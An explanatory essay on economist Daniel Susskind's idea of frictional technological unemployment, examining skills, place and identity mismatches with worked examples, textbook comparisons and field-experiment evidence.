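# Daniel Susskind on frictional technological unemployment: jobs that exist but stay out of workers' reach

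## What Susskind means by frictional technological unemployment

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that technological change can leave people out of work even when jobs are available. He calls this frictional technological unemployment. The displaced workers may lack the skills for the available jobs, live too far away, or refuse work that does not fit their sense of who they are. Technological unemployment is usually understood as a shortage of jobs, where machines do the work and employers need fewer people. Susskind set out the frictional kind in his book *A World Without Work* (2020). In *Work, Out of Reach*, a public lecture in London, Susskind (2026) said he expected it to be the main difficulty in the labour market for the next five to ten years.

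Susskind is a research professor at King's College London and professor of business at Gresham College, a London institution that offers free public lectures. He previously worked for the British government, including in the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street.

### Keynes's definition and the two forces

The phrase "technological unemployment" is much older than Susskind's work. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made it famous in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". He meant the unemployment that follows when people discover ways to save labour too quickly, "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour".

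Keynes pointed to the technical changes of his own day but did not explain why new uses for labour might be slow to appear, or might not appear at all. Susskind takes up that question. His frictional kind also stretches Keynes's definition a little, because the economy has found new uses for labour but the displaced workers do not fill the new jobs.

Susskind explains how technology changes the amount of work using a branch of economics that studies tasks instead of whole jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine seldom does all of them. Susskind (2025) distinguished two effects in *The Economics of Work and Technology*. Through the substituting force, machines take over tasks and lower the demand for people to do them. Through the complementing force, machines raise the demand for people at tasks that nobody has yet automated.

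The personal computer reduced demand for some workers and raised it for others. The United States had fewer than one for every hundred people in 1980 and more than sixty by the turn of the century, according to Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, a draft chapter for a handbook on AI governance. Office computers could store records and add up figures, so firms needed fewer clerks for those tasks. The computers also made people who could analyse the figures or write the software more productive, and firms wanted more of them.

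Susskind also describes two indirect ways the complementing force raises demand for workers. Higher productivity raises incomes, and people with more money buy more goods and services, which workers are needed to produce. People also change what they buy as they grow richer, so work appears in industries that hardly existed before. Whether total demand for human work rises or falls depends on whether the complementing force or the substituting force is larger. Susskind argues that the complementing force has been larger until now, and he calls this long period the Age of Labour. He thinks past predictions of mass worklessness were wrong because it is easy to see a machine replace a worker, while the new demand for work appears elsewhere and in less obvious forms.

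The balance could still change because machines gradually take on more of the tasks that people do, a process Susskind calls task encroachment. Economists in the early 2000s expected machines to do only "routine" tasks, for which a person could write down explicit rules, and people to keep the rest, including driving and medical diagnosis. Systems that learn from examples have since moved into those tasks too, because they do not need a person to write the rules. Encroachment adds to the substituting force, but how many people will have work also depends on how much new demand for people arises at the same time.

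### The frictional and structural kinds

With the two forces in place, Susskind's definitions are fairly exact. In frictional technological unemployment the complementing force is still the larger, so there is enough work for everyone, but displaced workers cannot or will not take it. He gives three main reasons:

- a skills mismatch, where displaced workers lack the abilities that the open jobs require;
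- a place mismatch, where the open jobs are in places where the displaced workers do not live;
- an identity mismatch, where people stay out of available work to protect their conception of themselves.

In structural technological unemployment, there would not be enough work for everyone who wants it even if all three mismatches disappeared.

Susskind illustrates frictional technological unemployment with the Greek myth of Tantalus, whom the gods punished by making him stand forever in a pool of water beneath fruit trees. The water sinks when he bends to drink, and the branches swing away when he reaches for them. The image suits a worker who lacks a qualification or lives in the wrong town. It suits the identity mismatch less well, because Tantalus wants fruit he can't reach, while a person who turns down a job could take it. Susskind is more careful in his written summary of the lecture,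 where he describes people as "unable or unwilling" to do the available work.

His wording for the structural kind varies more. In the 2026 lecture it meant too few jobs. In a 2020 interview with the journalist Tom Carver for *Are We Facing a World Without Work?*, Susskind described it as a lack of well-paid work. In the 2021 chapter, it means that demand for labour falls so far that some people no longer find it worthwhile to work. He adds there that falling demand may lead to worse pay and conditions as well as fewer jobs, and that mass joblessness is only the extreme case. An economy with a job for every person, many of them at wages too low to live on, would have structural technological unemployment under the 2020 wording but not the 2026 one.

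### A worked example

Suppose new machines displace 100 workers while 100 jobs open elsewhere. Sixty of the workers move into new jobs. Of the other 40, 20 lack the skills, 12 live too far away and 8 will not do the kind of work on offer. That leaves 40 people out of work and 40 jobs vacant. If all 40 could retrain, move or change their minds, everyone would be in work.

Now suppose that the machines displace 100 workers and only 60 jobs open. Every worker has the right skills, lives nearby and would gladly take any job. All 60 jobs are filled, leaving no vacancies and 40 people without work. Counting only the people without work would give 40 in both cases.

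As the example shows, unemployment is frictional in Susskind's sense when it would disappear if everyone could do, reach and accept any open job, and structural when it would remain.

Most real cases would probably be a mixture, and the same reasoning can split the total. Write *W* for the number of displaced workers, *J* for the number of open jobs (no more than *W*) and *F* for the number of jobs that the workers fill. The number left idle is then

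*W* − *F* = (*J* − *F*) + (*W* − *J*).

*J* − *F* is the number of vacancies that stay empty, the frictional part, and *W* − *J* is the number of people for whom there is no job at all, the structural part. If there are 100 workers and 60 of 80 jobs are filled, 40 people are out of work. Removing every obstacle would put 20 of them into work and leave 20 without a job.

The difficulty is deciding which jobs to count. If the 40 vacant jobs in the earlier example of 100 workers and 100 jobs pay too little to live on, the unemployment is frictional if they still count as open, but structural if only decently paid jobs count. Susskind's phrase "well-paid work" suggests the stricter count, but he gives no figure for what qualifies as well paid.

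### The same words in economics textbooks

Economists used the terms "frictional" and "structural" unemployment long before Susskind, mostly in other senses. Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.1 The Natural Rate of Unemployment* attributes frictional unemployment to the time people spend looking for a job. The chapter's example is a programmer who loses her job, sees an advertisement for clerical work and sensibly keeps looking for something that uses her skills. Such spells are usually short. In 2007, a good year for American workers, 36% of the unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks, and only about one in six for 27 weeks or more.

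Structural unemployment, in the usual textbook sense, lasts longer and comes from a mismatch between workers and jobs. OpenStax's *21.4 What Causes Changes in Unemployment over the Long Run* applies the term to people who lack the skills employers value, such as the aerospace engineers who lost their jobs when the American space programme shrank in the 1970s. The Macmillan chapter includes mismatches of location, such as Michigan's long surplus of workers after its car industry declined. Lumen Learning's *Types of Unemployment* notes that structural unemployment can exist even when there are as many jobs as workers. Susskind would call that case, with 100 workers and 100 jobs, frictional, so his use of the term is close to what most textbooks mean by structural.

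| Situation | Usual textbook name | Susskind's name |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable job is open, and the worker has not found it yet | Frictional | None |
| Jobs are open, but a worker displaced by technology lacks the skills or lives elsewhere | Structural | Frictional |
| Jobs are open, but a worker displaced by technology refuses them because of identity | Frictional, while the worker keeps searching | Frictional |
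| A recession has left too few jobs | Cyclical | None |
| Technology has lowered the demand for human work for good | Varies | Structural |

N. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics* departs from the usual pattern. In a commentary on the book, Stuart Birks (2014) complained that Mankiw places lasting mismatches of skill and location under "frictional" unemployment and keeps "structural" for labour markets with too few jobs for everyone who wants one. Susskind's division is nearly the same, but he attributes the shortage of jobs to a fall in the demand for human work itself, whereas Mankiw blames wages that minimum-wage laws, unions or employers hold above the level at which supply and demand would balance.

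Susskind's terms have an advantage over the traditional ones. Birks sorts unemployment in the traditional way, by whether a vacancy exists and whether it matches the worker. He calls unemployment cyclical when no vacancy exists, meaning that it belongs to a downturn in the economy. That leaves no category for a lack of vacancies that outlasts the downturn, the possibility that worries Susskind in the longer run. Susskind calls this "structural" unemployment. He also includes identity mismatches, which textbook lists tend to leave out.

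The drawback of the word "frictional" is that it sounds mild to anyone who has taken an economics course. According to the Macmillan chapter, a limited amount of frictional unemployment may even be a good thing, because the economy gains when people take time to find work that suits them. That reasoning does not fit a former factory worker who has been idle for ten years. The word can also suggest the wrong remedy. Birks recommends making the job search easier for textbook frictional unemployment, and changing the skills or location of the workers or the jobs for textbook structural unemployment. Despite their name, Susskind's skills and place mismatches call for the second remedy, because a better job website will not help someone who already knows about the vacancies but cannot fill them.

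Unemployment in a recession differs from both of Susskind's kinds. It arises because spending falls and firms cut back, and it shrinks when spending recovers. The American unemployment rate reached 10% in late 2009, after the financial crisis, and was 3.5% in the first two months of 2020, according to OpenStax. The 100 workers and 60 jobs in the worked example could fit either a recession or a permanent fall in the demand for labour, and the test would give the same answer for both. To call the shortage structural in Susskind's sense, one has to show that technology caused it and that a recovery would not end it. Frictional technological unemployment is easier to distinguish from recession unemployment, at least in principle, because there are vacancies.

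### Unemployment figures and participation in the labour force

Official statistics count people without a job as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Those who neither have a job nor look for one are outside the labour force, which an LMU textbook defines as people who are employed or actively searching. The participation rate measures the share of people inside the labour force. Who counts as employed is partly a matter of convention. In the United States, according to Boston University's *Macroeconomics in Context* (2022), someone with a paid job who was off sick all week counts as employed, and so does someone who works unpaid for more than fifteen hours a week in a family business.

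This rule leaves out many of the people Susskind describes. In the first case, 60 people are in work and 40 are idle. If all 40 are looking for jobs, the unemployment rate is 40%. If 25 of them give up, the labour force shrinks to 75 people, of whom 15 are unemployed, and the rate falls to 20%, although nobody has found a job. The change shows up in the participation rate, which drops from 100% to 75%. People in a lasting mismatch seem especially likely to stop looking. According to another Macmillan textbook, the structurally unemployed, in the usual sense, are often out of work for long periods, and some then stop searching.

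Susskind treats withdrawal from work as part of the problem. In a passage quoted in getAbstract's review of his book, he writes that more and more working-age Americans "are abandoning the world of work altogether" and calls this a cause for alarm. The long decline is clearest among men. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) put the participation rate of American men of prime working age at about 97% in the 1950s and about 88% at the time of writing. Technology may not explain all of that fall, or even most of it. People also leave the labour force because they are ill, are studying or have children to look after, and the participation rate doesn't distinguish them from people displaced by machines.

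Neither rate reflects a worker's move from a good job to a bad one. In a summary of the book, Diana (2020) writes that Susskind sees people in the middle of the labour market facing a choice. They can acquire the skills for better jobs, which is getting harder, or move down to less skilled work. Those who move down count as employed. Susskind (2025) objects to judging the effect of technology by the number of jobs alone because the nature of the jobs may change as well. In the worked example, the 60 people who found new work might include a machinist who now stacks shelves for half the pay.

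## Jobs that need other skills or lie in other places

In two of Susskind's three mismatches, people want an open job but lack the skills it needs or live too far away. He thinks both gaps are widening.

### The race between education and technology

Economists often describe the skills mismatch as a race, an image that Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz made popular in their book *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). New technology raises the demand for educated workers, while schools and universities raise the supply. When demand grows faster, graduates' pay pulls away from other people's, and when supply grows faster the gap narrows. In its usual form the relationship is

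ln *R* = (*D* − ln(*S*/*U*)) / *σ*,

where *R* is graduates' pay divided by non-graduates' pay, *S* and *U* are the numbers of graduates and non-graduates, *D* measures how far technology and other changes tilt demand towards graduates, and *σ* measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. Suppose *σ* is 2 and the ratio of graduates to non-graduates doubles. If demand stands still, graduates' relative pay falls by about 29%. If their relative pay does not fall at all, relative demand for them must have doubled too.

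Something like the second case happened in Britain. In the second half of the 20th century the share of graduates rose steeply, but their pay advantage hardly changed. Susskind points out that the advantage would have grown a good deal if the supply of graduates had stayed the same. He takes this as a sign that sending more people to university was a sound response to technological change, at least then.

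Workers could keep up more easily in earlier stages of the race. Susskind argues that farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move into factories with relative ease, because factory work was also manual and they could learn the new skills quickly. As production grew more complex, employers wanted machinists, electricians and engineers. Few people in the early 19th century could have done those jobs, since most could not read or do arithmetic, but mass schooling eventually taught the skills. This account covers generations, so it does not show how a farm labourer of fifty fared, and some of the easy moves may have been made by labourers' children rather than by the labourers themselves.

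Moving to another job is harder because the middle of the labour market has shrunk. According to Wally Boston's blog review of *A World Without Work*, the book argues that from the 1980s technology favoured low-skilled and high-skilled workers and reduced the opportunities for those in between. Many middle-paid jobs in offices and factories consisted of the routine tasks that computers took over first. A displaced clerk or machine operator therefore has fewer jobs to move into at the same pay, and the better jobs may require years of study.

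### Why the skills gap may be widening

Susskind gives two reasons for thinking that workers are losing ground. The first is that education systems are running into limits. He says it is very difficult to get more than 90% of people to finish secondary school, or more than 50% to graduate from university. These are rough observations about what countries have managed, and he does not argue that the numbers could not go higher. Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, note that university participation across wealthy economies has reached record highs, but that a degree now gives less of an advantage in the job market. This smaller advantage is a more serious problem for the old strategy than a ceiling on numbers would be.

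His second reason is that workers need increasingly advanced skills to keep up with technology. In the United States, the pay of people with postgraduate degrees has risen steadily for decades relative to that of people who stopped after college. This is what one would expect if technology increasingly rewards advanced skills, but there are other possible explanations. People who go on to postgraduate study may differ in other ways from those who do not, and employers with many graduate applicants may use a further degree to choose among them, even if the work has not become harder.

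Demand for labour has also grown recently in some jobs that do not require a university degree. Murnane (2026), in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, a review of Susskind's latest book, reports that AI has cut demand for workers in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping but raised it in engineering and data science, in construction, and in heating and cooling. A bookkeeper who wants to install heating systems still faces a skills mismatch, but the remedy is a trade course rather than a master's degree.

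### The case against future-proof skills

In *Education*, a lecture he gave in May, Susskind (2026) says that more education remains the best response to frictional technological unemployment for now, but he thinks its content has to change. He begins by arguing against trying to identify "future-proof" skills, which AI will supposedly not acquire for a long time, and training people in them.

His main example is coding. In 2014 England became the first country to make coding lessons compulsory in both primary and secondary schools, starting at age five. Michael Gove, the education secretary behind the change, said it would give every child the computing skills to succeed in the 21st century. Other governments followed, and politicians began to recommend coding to displaced workers. At a 2019 rally in New Hampshire, Joe Biden said that "anybody who can throw coal into a furnace can learn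 to program". Then chatbots appeared that were especially good at writing code. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90% of its own code.

Susskind concludes that the policy barely prepared children for the next five years, which is a little harsh. A child who was five in 2014 was only about 17 in 2026, and most of that first cohort had not yet looked for a full-time job. Murnane also reports that demand for data scientists has risen, and programming lessons may teach some careful reasoning even if nobody pays for the code. The example still supports Susskind's argument, because it shows how badly a government can misjudge which skills machines will acquire.

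Susskind also doubts such forecasts because, as he said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, even the people who build a technology often cannot tell beforehand whether it will replace workers or make them more useful. Cash machines took over the most visible part of a bank teller's job, yet the number of tellers in the United States rose because the economy grew and banks gave tellers other work, such as advising customers. A technology's effect can also change later. Satellite navigation helps a human driver find the way, but in a driverless car it helps the machine that has replaced the driver.

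This is a shift from his earlier advice. In *A World Without Work*, according to Wally Boston's review, Susskind wanted schools to draw on human faculties that machines lacked, and he named social workers, paramedics and schoolteachers as people whose tasks were hard to automate. That comes close to the idea he now rejects. Part of the earlier advice remains in the 2026 book, where he expects care work, nursing, teaching and the arts to gain in value if AI becomes able to do nearly everything else. His reason is now that people want a human to be involved, whether or not machines have the necessary skills.

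Murnane, also an economist, agrees with Susskind that nobody should choose a child's career by guessing which jobs AI won't affect. They disagree about "soft skills" such as communication and teamwork. Susskind disputes economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will make these skills more important, and points to programs that imitate empathy convincingly. Murnane replies that Ben Weidmann and David Deming have shown that soft skills remain useful as AI develops. But their study dates from 2020, before the current chatbots existed, so it cannot settle how those chatbots will affect the value of soft skills.

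### Basic skills and the critical use of AI

Susskind would prepare people for uncertainty instead of forecasting which skills they will need. He thinks schools should first secure literacy, numeracy and critical thinking, because whatever skills turn out to be valuable will build on them. Borrowing a term from game theory, he calls this a no-regret strategy, one that is worthwhile whatever happens. He is worried because basic skills have been declining. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, regularly tests 15-year-olds in mathematics and reading, and in 2022 it tested about 700,000 of them in 81 countries. Scores held roughly steady from 2000 to 2009 and then fell, and its tests of adults show a similar decline. The fall began too early for AI to have started it, but Susskind fears that AI will make it worse, because pupils can now use it to do the exercises that used to build these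 skills.

He also wants education at every level to spend about a third of its time on the use of AI, including its weaknesses. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected almost 1,500 cases involving material that AI had invented, such as nonexistent precedents. The lawyers who relied on it knew how to operate the system but did not check the results.

In *Education isn't working*, Daisy Christodoulou (2025), who works on school assessment, argues that heavy use of AI in class would defeat the purpose of being there. Classrooms exist for learning, whereas workplaces exist to get tasks done efficiently. Pupils who let AI do the task will not learn the complex skills that jobs using AI reward. Susskind's answer in *What Should My Children Do?*, published in September 2026, is to teach and test pupils both with and without AI, using the calculator as his model. Hengesbaugh recounts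 in *Thought for the week* that after an argument in the 1970s over whether to ban calculators, schools taught both arithmetic by hand and calculator use, and set some tests with calculators and some without.

The comparison is useful for organising a timetable but weaker as a guide to AI itself, as Susskind acknowledged in the May lecture, because people can trust a calculator's answer without checking it. Catching a chatbot's mistake requires knowing the subject fairly well, which is a reason to teach the basics first and to be wary of giving a third of the week to AI.

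### Retraining adults

All of this mostly helps people who are still at school, but the workers in a skills mismatch today are adults. By Susskind's figures, an American state school spends about $18,000 a year on each pupil from the age of five to 18, and public support for an undergraduate averages a further $13,000 a year. An adult receives about $10 a year through public programmes. That adds up to $470 over the 47 years from 18 to 65, compared with $234,000 for a pupil's time at school. Even Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which Susskind considers easily the most ambitious, gives people over 40 a single credit worth about $3,000.

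The $10 is an average over all adults, most of whom are not on a course, so it does not measure what a laid-off worker in a public programme gets. It also excludes what employers spend. Still, a government that intended adults to change occupation in mid-life would surely spend more.

Susskind calls adult education "a complete mess", citing a Harvard team's report on American job training, but he gives no results from programmes that moved displaced workers into better jobs. Low spending shows that governments have not seriously tried retraining, but he still needs evidence that it works when they do. Wally Boston's review of the 2020 book noted data suggesting that not everyone can retrain. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted programmes over sweeping ones because AI will affect different jobs so unevenly. That advice is hard to follow if Susskind is right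 to be uncertain about future jobs, because a government can only target a course if it has some idea which jobs will exist when it ends. Short courses for existing vacancies would reduce the risk of training people for jobs that disappear, but would not remove it.

### What employers ask for

Retraining also assumes that the shortcoming is on the workers' side. *Rethinking the skills gap*, a research review by economists at the University of Warwick, lists three things that could keep a skills gap open: workers may fail to learn what employers want, wages may give them too little reason to learn it, or firms may fail to adapt their jobs to the people available.

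The review describes a test that helps to separate these. If workers can move freely between industries, industries that are hard to get into should pay more and those that hire readily should pay less, so that neither is clearly the better choice. If some industries both pay well and hire readily while others do neither, something must be keeping workers out of the good ones, probably a lack of skills. In American data from 1979 to 2010, such barriers accounted for only part of the mismatch. Much of it came from firms that did not replace hard-to-fill posts with ones that were easier to fill. Employers' inability to pay enough to attract applicants was not the main cause.

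Some of those firms had no choice, because the post was essential. Others screened too strictly. A company may demand years of experience for a junior job, or a school may consider only mathematics graduates for a mathematics post that an accountant could fill. Training does little for applicants rejected for lacking a particular credential. The data end in 2010, so they cannot show whether AI has changed the balance. They still weaken the assumption that every unfilled job results from a failure of education.

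Low pay may matter more in some occupations than overall. In Britain, job postings ran about 20% above their pre-pandemic level from 2021, and most of the extra vacancies were in lower-skilled, lower-paid work such as warehousing and lorry driving. Warehouse jobs do not require advanced education, so pay, hours or location would more plausibly explain why they stay unfilled.

### Where the jobs are

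Susskind argues that where people live now matters more than ever for finding work, although writers in the early years of the internet announced the death of distance. His first example is the American rust belt, the old manufacturing region around the Great Lakes. Apart from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, the US cities that lost the largest shares of their population between 2000 and 2010 were Detroit, Cleveland, Cincinnati, Pittsburgh, Toledo and St Louis, some of which lost up to a quarter. Meanwhile, technology was making Silicon Valley rich, and in 2024 the area received more than half of venture capital funding.

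Susskind blames technology for the decline of manufacturing in these cities, though foreign competition also contributed. The population figures show people leaving, and moving away resolves a mismatch of place. His argument is about the people who stayed, and the 2020 book has better evidence on them. Half of American college graduates have left the state of their birth by the age of 30, compared with only 17% of people who dropped out of high school.

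Job growth has also been concentrated in large cities. American urban areas with more than a million people have produced about 72% of the country's employment growth since the financial crisis. More than half of Americans live in these areas, but the areas' share of job growth is larger than their share of the population. Urban areas with between 50,000 and 250,000 people contributed less than 6%, and in many smaller communities employment was still below its level before the crisis.

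Against this, the Warwick review finds that place mismatch adds very little to American unemployment. One study of job seekers and vacancies on a job website found that an extra ten miles made a person about 35% less likely to apply for a job, yet moving every job seeker to the best possible place would have raised hiring by only about 5%. The gain is small because most job seekers already live about as near to vacancies as everyone else does. The average hides differences between groups, notably for women, who do more of the caring at home and are less able to commute far. It also covers only people who are applying for jobs, so it leaves out the kind of person Susskind has in mind, such as a former steelworker who gave up looking ten years ago. The finding is therefore evidence against a large effect on unemployment, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on workforce participation.

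Even low-skilled workers who are willing to move now gain less by doing so. In the 1950s both high-skilled and low-skilled Americans earned more in densely populated places, but by about 2015 only the high-skilled did. A worker without a degree who leaves a cheap town for an expensive city may now earn the same wage and pay much higher rent, so staying can be sensible. For that worker the place mismatch is largely a skills mismatch, because the city jobs that pay enough to justify the move require a degree.

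### Moving jobs or moving people

Governments can try to bring work to places that have lost it, but Britain's former coalfields suggest this is hard, since they still have lower employment decades after the pits closed. The closures also harmed children. Those who grew up in areas with more pit closures relative to population were shorter than others in early childhood, and a smaller gap remained in their late forties. Politics and cheaper fuels helped to close the pits, so the coalfields are better evidence of how long a local collapse lasts than of the effects of technology.

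Economists call attempts to revive particular areas place-based policies. Susskind quotes a survey which found that evidence of their effects in Europe, and in Britain especially, "is still limited", and he infers that the policies are not very effective. The evidence could equally be limited because nobody has measured the effects well. According to the Warwick review, people in England and Wales search for work so close to home that a boost to jobs in one area does little for its neighbours. Subsidised jobs would therefore have to go to the right town, since jobs in a prosperous city an hour away would be too far for most of its residents to consider.

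The other option is to help people leave. In the late 2000s Tim Leunig and James Swaffield proposed this in "Cities Unlimited", a pamphlet for Policy Exchange, a think tank with close ties to the Conservative Party. They wanted to encourage large numbers of people to move to London and the South East, because they saw "no realistic prospect" that Britain's struggling towns would catch up with those places. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, called the idea insane.

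It was politically hopeless, but the reasoning was not absurd. If the jobs will not come, a family that moves may do better than one that waits for regeneration. Graduates, though, gain most from a big city and already move most readily. Help with moving would do less for workers without degrees unless it also covered training and affordable housing, and a town that loses its younger and better-qualified people is harder to revive for those who remain. The best argument for improving place-based policy, despite its poor record, is that it at least aims to help the people who are going to stay.

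### Remote work and AI in big-city offices

Remote work only partly solves the problem of jobs being in other places. A person in Toledo can now work for a company in San Francisco without leaving home, but the jobs that people can do from home are mostly desk jobs, and many require qualifications that a former factory worker does not have. Nurses and builders still have to be where the patients and the buildings are. Remote work therefore most helps graduates in declining places, who were already the most likely to leave.

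AI may change the geography of work more. Susskind ties technology to place through the cities where companies develop it, but the jobs AI destroys need not be far from those cities, as they were with industrial automation. Chatbots are good at writing, programming and analysis, which many people in big cities do for a living. Murnane reports rising demand in construction and in heating and cooling, among other occupations, and every town has jobs in these two. If those trends last, smaller places could close some of the gap. The losses will not all fall on big cities, though, because companies also employ people in customer service and data entry in towns where they have put call centres and back offices to save on rent.

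A narrower gap between regions would not necessarily help workers. If London or New York loses office jobs while a former coal town gains none, the gap shrinks, and so does the place mismatch. But people in the coal town still have no more jobs nearby, and they have fewer to move to elsewhere.

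## Jobs refused because of identity

In an identity mismatch, people turn down work they could do and could easily reach, because it clashes with who they think they are. In his written summary of the 2026 lecture, Susskind calls it the most underexplored of the three mismatches and perhaps the most significant.

Under this definition, a person has an identity mismatch when a job is open, they have the skills for it and live within reach of it, but they refuse it because they think it is not work for people like them. Someone who refuses because of low pay or night shifts has no identity mismatch. Unemployment from an identity mismatch is technological only if technology is also the reason the person needs a new job.

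Susskind has loosened that last condition. In a January talk at the Oxford Martin School (2020), he spoke only of displaced workers, whose identity was tied to the kind of work they had lost. By October, in an interview with Carlsson-Szlezak (2020) for *Book Interview*, he spoke of people in general. Most of his examples in the 2026 lecture are graduates who never lost a job to a machine.

The phrase "identity mismatch" is older than Susskind's book. PJ Media (2017) quotes the economist Lawrence Katz telling the *New York Times* that American men were staying out of health care jobs because of "an identity mismatch" rather than a lack of skill.

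### American men and pink-collar work

Katz's example also fits Susskind's theory best. Machines have displaced many American men from manufacturing, while demand is growing for pink-collar work, meaning jobs that mostly women do. According to Susskind, women make up 97.7% of American preschool and kindergarten teachers, 92.2% of nurses and 82.5% of social workers. He gave the same percentages in January 2020, so they were at least six years old by the time of the lecture.

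Susskind is careful to say only that "some" believe men laid off from manufacturing would rather not work at all than become nurses, social workers or teachers. He cites no survey of men who turned down such jobs. These jobs are also awkward examples because they require qualifications. A laid-off machinist would face a skills mismatch even if he were willing to become a nurse.

Health aides need much less training, so their work is a better test. But according to an article on the Center for Jobs site, these jobs pay much less than the factory jobs men have lost and require very different skills, and people see them as women's work. Because all three reasons apply, nobody can tell from the unfilled jobs how much identity matters.

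Some men do take such jobs when they need one. Route Fifty's *Unemployment Pushes More Men to Take on Female-Dominated Jobs* (2020) suggests that some will do so only for higher pay or more prestige, which would mean that their objection to women's work is not absolute. It adds that straight white men in these fields often rise quickly into management, an advantage that researchers call the glass escalator.

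### Graduates who wait for better jobs

Susskind's other cases come from Asia. South Korea went from widespread illiteracy in 1945 to an intense competition for education, and Seoul alone now has 24,000 cram schools. Many of the people who succeed in this competition end up without work. In 2024, Susskind says, almost 60% of unemployed Koreans had a university degree, nearly twice the American proportion.

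The 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of workers have degrees. If graduates also made up 60% of the labour force, they would be no more likely to be unemployed than anyone else. If they made up half of it, their unemployment rate would be one and a half times that of other workers. A little over half of Koreans aged 25 to 64 have a college or university qualification, so the gap in unemployment rates is probably modest. Age may explain part of it, since young people are more likely to be looking for work and about 70% of Koreans in their late twenties and early thirties have been to college or university.

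The United States is a more informative comparison. About half of American adults also have a college or university qualification, yet by Susskind's figures graduates are only about 30% of the unemployed. That would make their unemployment rate less than half that of other Americans. A degree therefore seems to protect Americans from unemployment much better than it protects Koreans. Korean graduates may be holding out for better jobs, as Susskind believes, or Korea may have too few jobs that use a degree.

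Susskind says that Korean graduates reject the available work because its pay and status are too low and it is too insecure. Of these reasons, only status has much to do with identity.

In China, people call well-educated young adults who live at home and wait for high-status work "rotten-tail kids", a name taken from the term for the country's unfinished buildings. Some young people in Japan do temporary or part-time work while they hope to become a *seishain*, a regular employee with something like a job for life. In India, many young people turn down private employers because they hope for a *sarkari naukri*, a government job, although far more people apply than the government can hire.

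| Group | Did technology take their job? | Are they out of work? | Other reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American men from factories | Often | Yes | Lower pay, missing qualifications |
| Korean graduates | No evidence | Yes | Low pay, insecurity |
| China's "rotten-tail kids" | No evidence | Yes | Parents' support makes waiting cheaper |
| Japanese waiting for regular posts | No evidence | No, they have temporary or part-time work | Regular posts are far more secure |
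| Indians waiting for government posts | No evidence | Often | Government posts are secure |

Automation could still have affected the graduates indirectly by reducing the number of good entry-level jobs, but Susskind offers no evidence that this happened in any of the four countries. The Japanese example also doesn't fit, because people in temporary or part-time jobs are not staying out of work to protect an identity.

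### Refusal without identity

Economists usually explain why people turn down jobs and wait by their reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they will accept a job. This wage rises when they have a good chance of something better.

Suppose a graduate with a 35-year career ahead can start now in a job that pays $20,000 a year, or spend two years preparing for an examination that leads to a post paying $40,000. Preparing leaves no time for work, so it costs $40,000 in lost earnings. Passing brings an extra $20,000 a year for 33 years, or $660,000. If we ignore interest and assume that those who fail can still get the $20,000 job, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of passing is above about 6%. A graduate may therefore refuse the first job for financial reasons alone.

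This explanation fits the Indian queue and probably much of the Korean case. It works less well when taking the available job would not harm the chance of a better one. For example, a graduate might be able to work in a shop in the mornings and study in the afternoons, but refuse because they don't want to be seen behind a counter. That graduate is giving up income for some reason other than career prospects.

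The identity and reservation wage explanations therefore overlap, because a person will want more pay to do a job that offends their sense of self. To find out what has raised someone's reservation wage, a researcher needs to compare jobs that are alike in pay, hours and prospects and differ only in whom people think the work is for.

### Separating identity from pay

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton brought identity into economics with a model they published in 2000. In it, people belong to social categories such as "man" or "woman", each with ideas about how its members should behave. Breaking those rules causes anxiety and discomfort, which Akerlof and Kranton count as a loss. A man who takes a job he regards as women's work suffers this loss even if the wage is good.

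Oh (2021), in *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, turned the idea into something that an experiment can measure. In a simplified version of her model, the lowest pay a worker will accept is

*R* = *b* + *vt* + *F*,

where *b* is what the worker gains by staying out of the job, *v* is the unpleasantness of an hour of the work, *t* is the number of hours, and *F* is the cost of doing that kind of work at all. Boredom and tiredness grow with the hours. A breach of identity happens in the first minute, so it belongs mainly in *F*. If identity matters, people should refuse even a very short spell of the wrong work.

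Oh tested this in rural Odisha, in eastern India, where people associate some tasks with particular castes. She offered one-day jobs to 630 male labourers from seven castes. Every job lasted five hours and paid the same. The men would spend most of that time making paper bags, a task with no caste association, and 10 to 90 minutes on a second task, in private. Some second tasks were associated with a caste, such as washing clothes, while others were similar but neutral, such as washing farm tools. Each man accepted or declined every offer, and Oh then picked one offer at random and carried out his decision on it, so he had a reason to answer truthfully.

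The men were 23 percentage points less likely to accept a task that belonged to a higher-ranking caste than a neutral one. For tasks of lower-ranking castes, the gap was 51 points. Men refused jobs that involved even a little of such a task, and refusals rose only slightly as the time spent on it increased. Their decisions did not depend on whether other people would learn of them, which suggests that the men were not mainly worried about their reputation.

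Oh then measured how much money workers would give up to avoid such tasks. She hired another 106 men to make paper bags and offered them a bonus to switch tasks for part of the day. Some 43% turned down ten times their daily wage rather than spend ten minutes on another caste's task, 28 percentage points more than refused neutral tasks. Most of those who agreed wanted a bonus of no more than a tenth of a day's pay, so the task was evidently not hard or disgusting in itself.

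This is the best evidence that an identity mismatch can exist. Pay, security and prospects were the same across the offers, so a hope of something better cannot explain the difference. But caste rules are unusually strict, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about how a machinist in Ohio would behave. The evidence also does not explain the queue for government posts in India, where the alternatives differ in pay and security as well as prestige.

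Irmert's *Bound by Tradition* (2026) comes closer to Susskind's American example. She studied the children of immigrants in Europe, who share a labour market with their neighbours but may inherit their parents' ideas about men's and women's work. She used Swedish population records and surveys from 39 European countries. Men were about 4% to 7% less likely to work in an occupation when the share of women in it was ten percentage points higher in their parents' country. Women showed no similar reluctance to enter men's occupations.

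Men without a college education, the group that worries Susskind most in the United States, accounted for the result. The effect is fairly small, however, and it concerns which occupation a man enters, not whether he has a job. A man who avoids nursing because of this norm may become a lorry driver instead.

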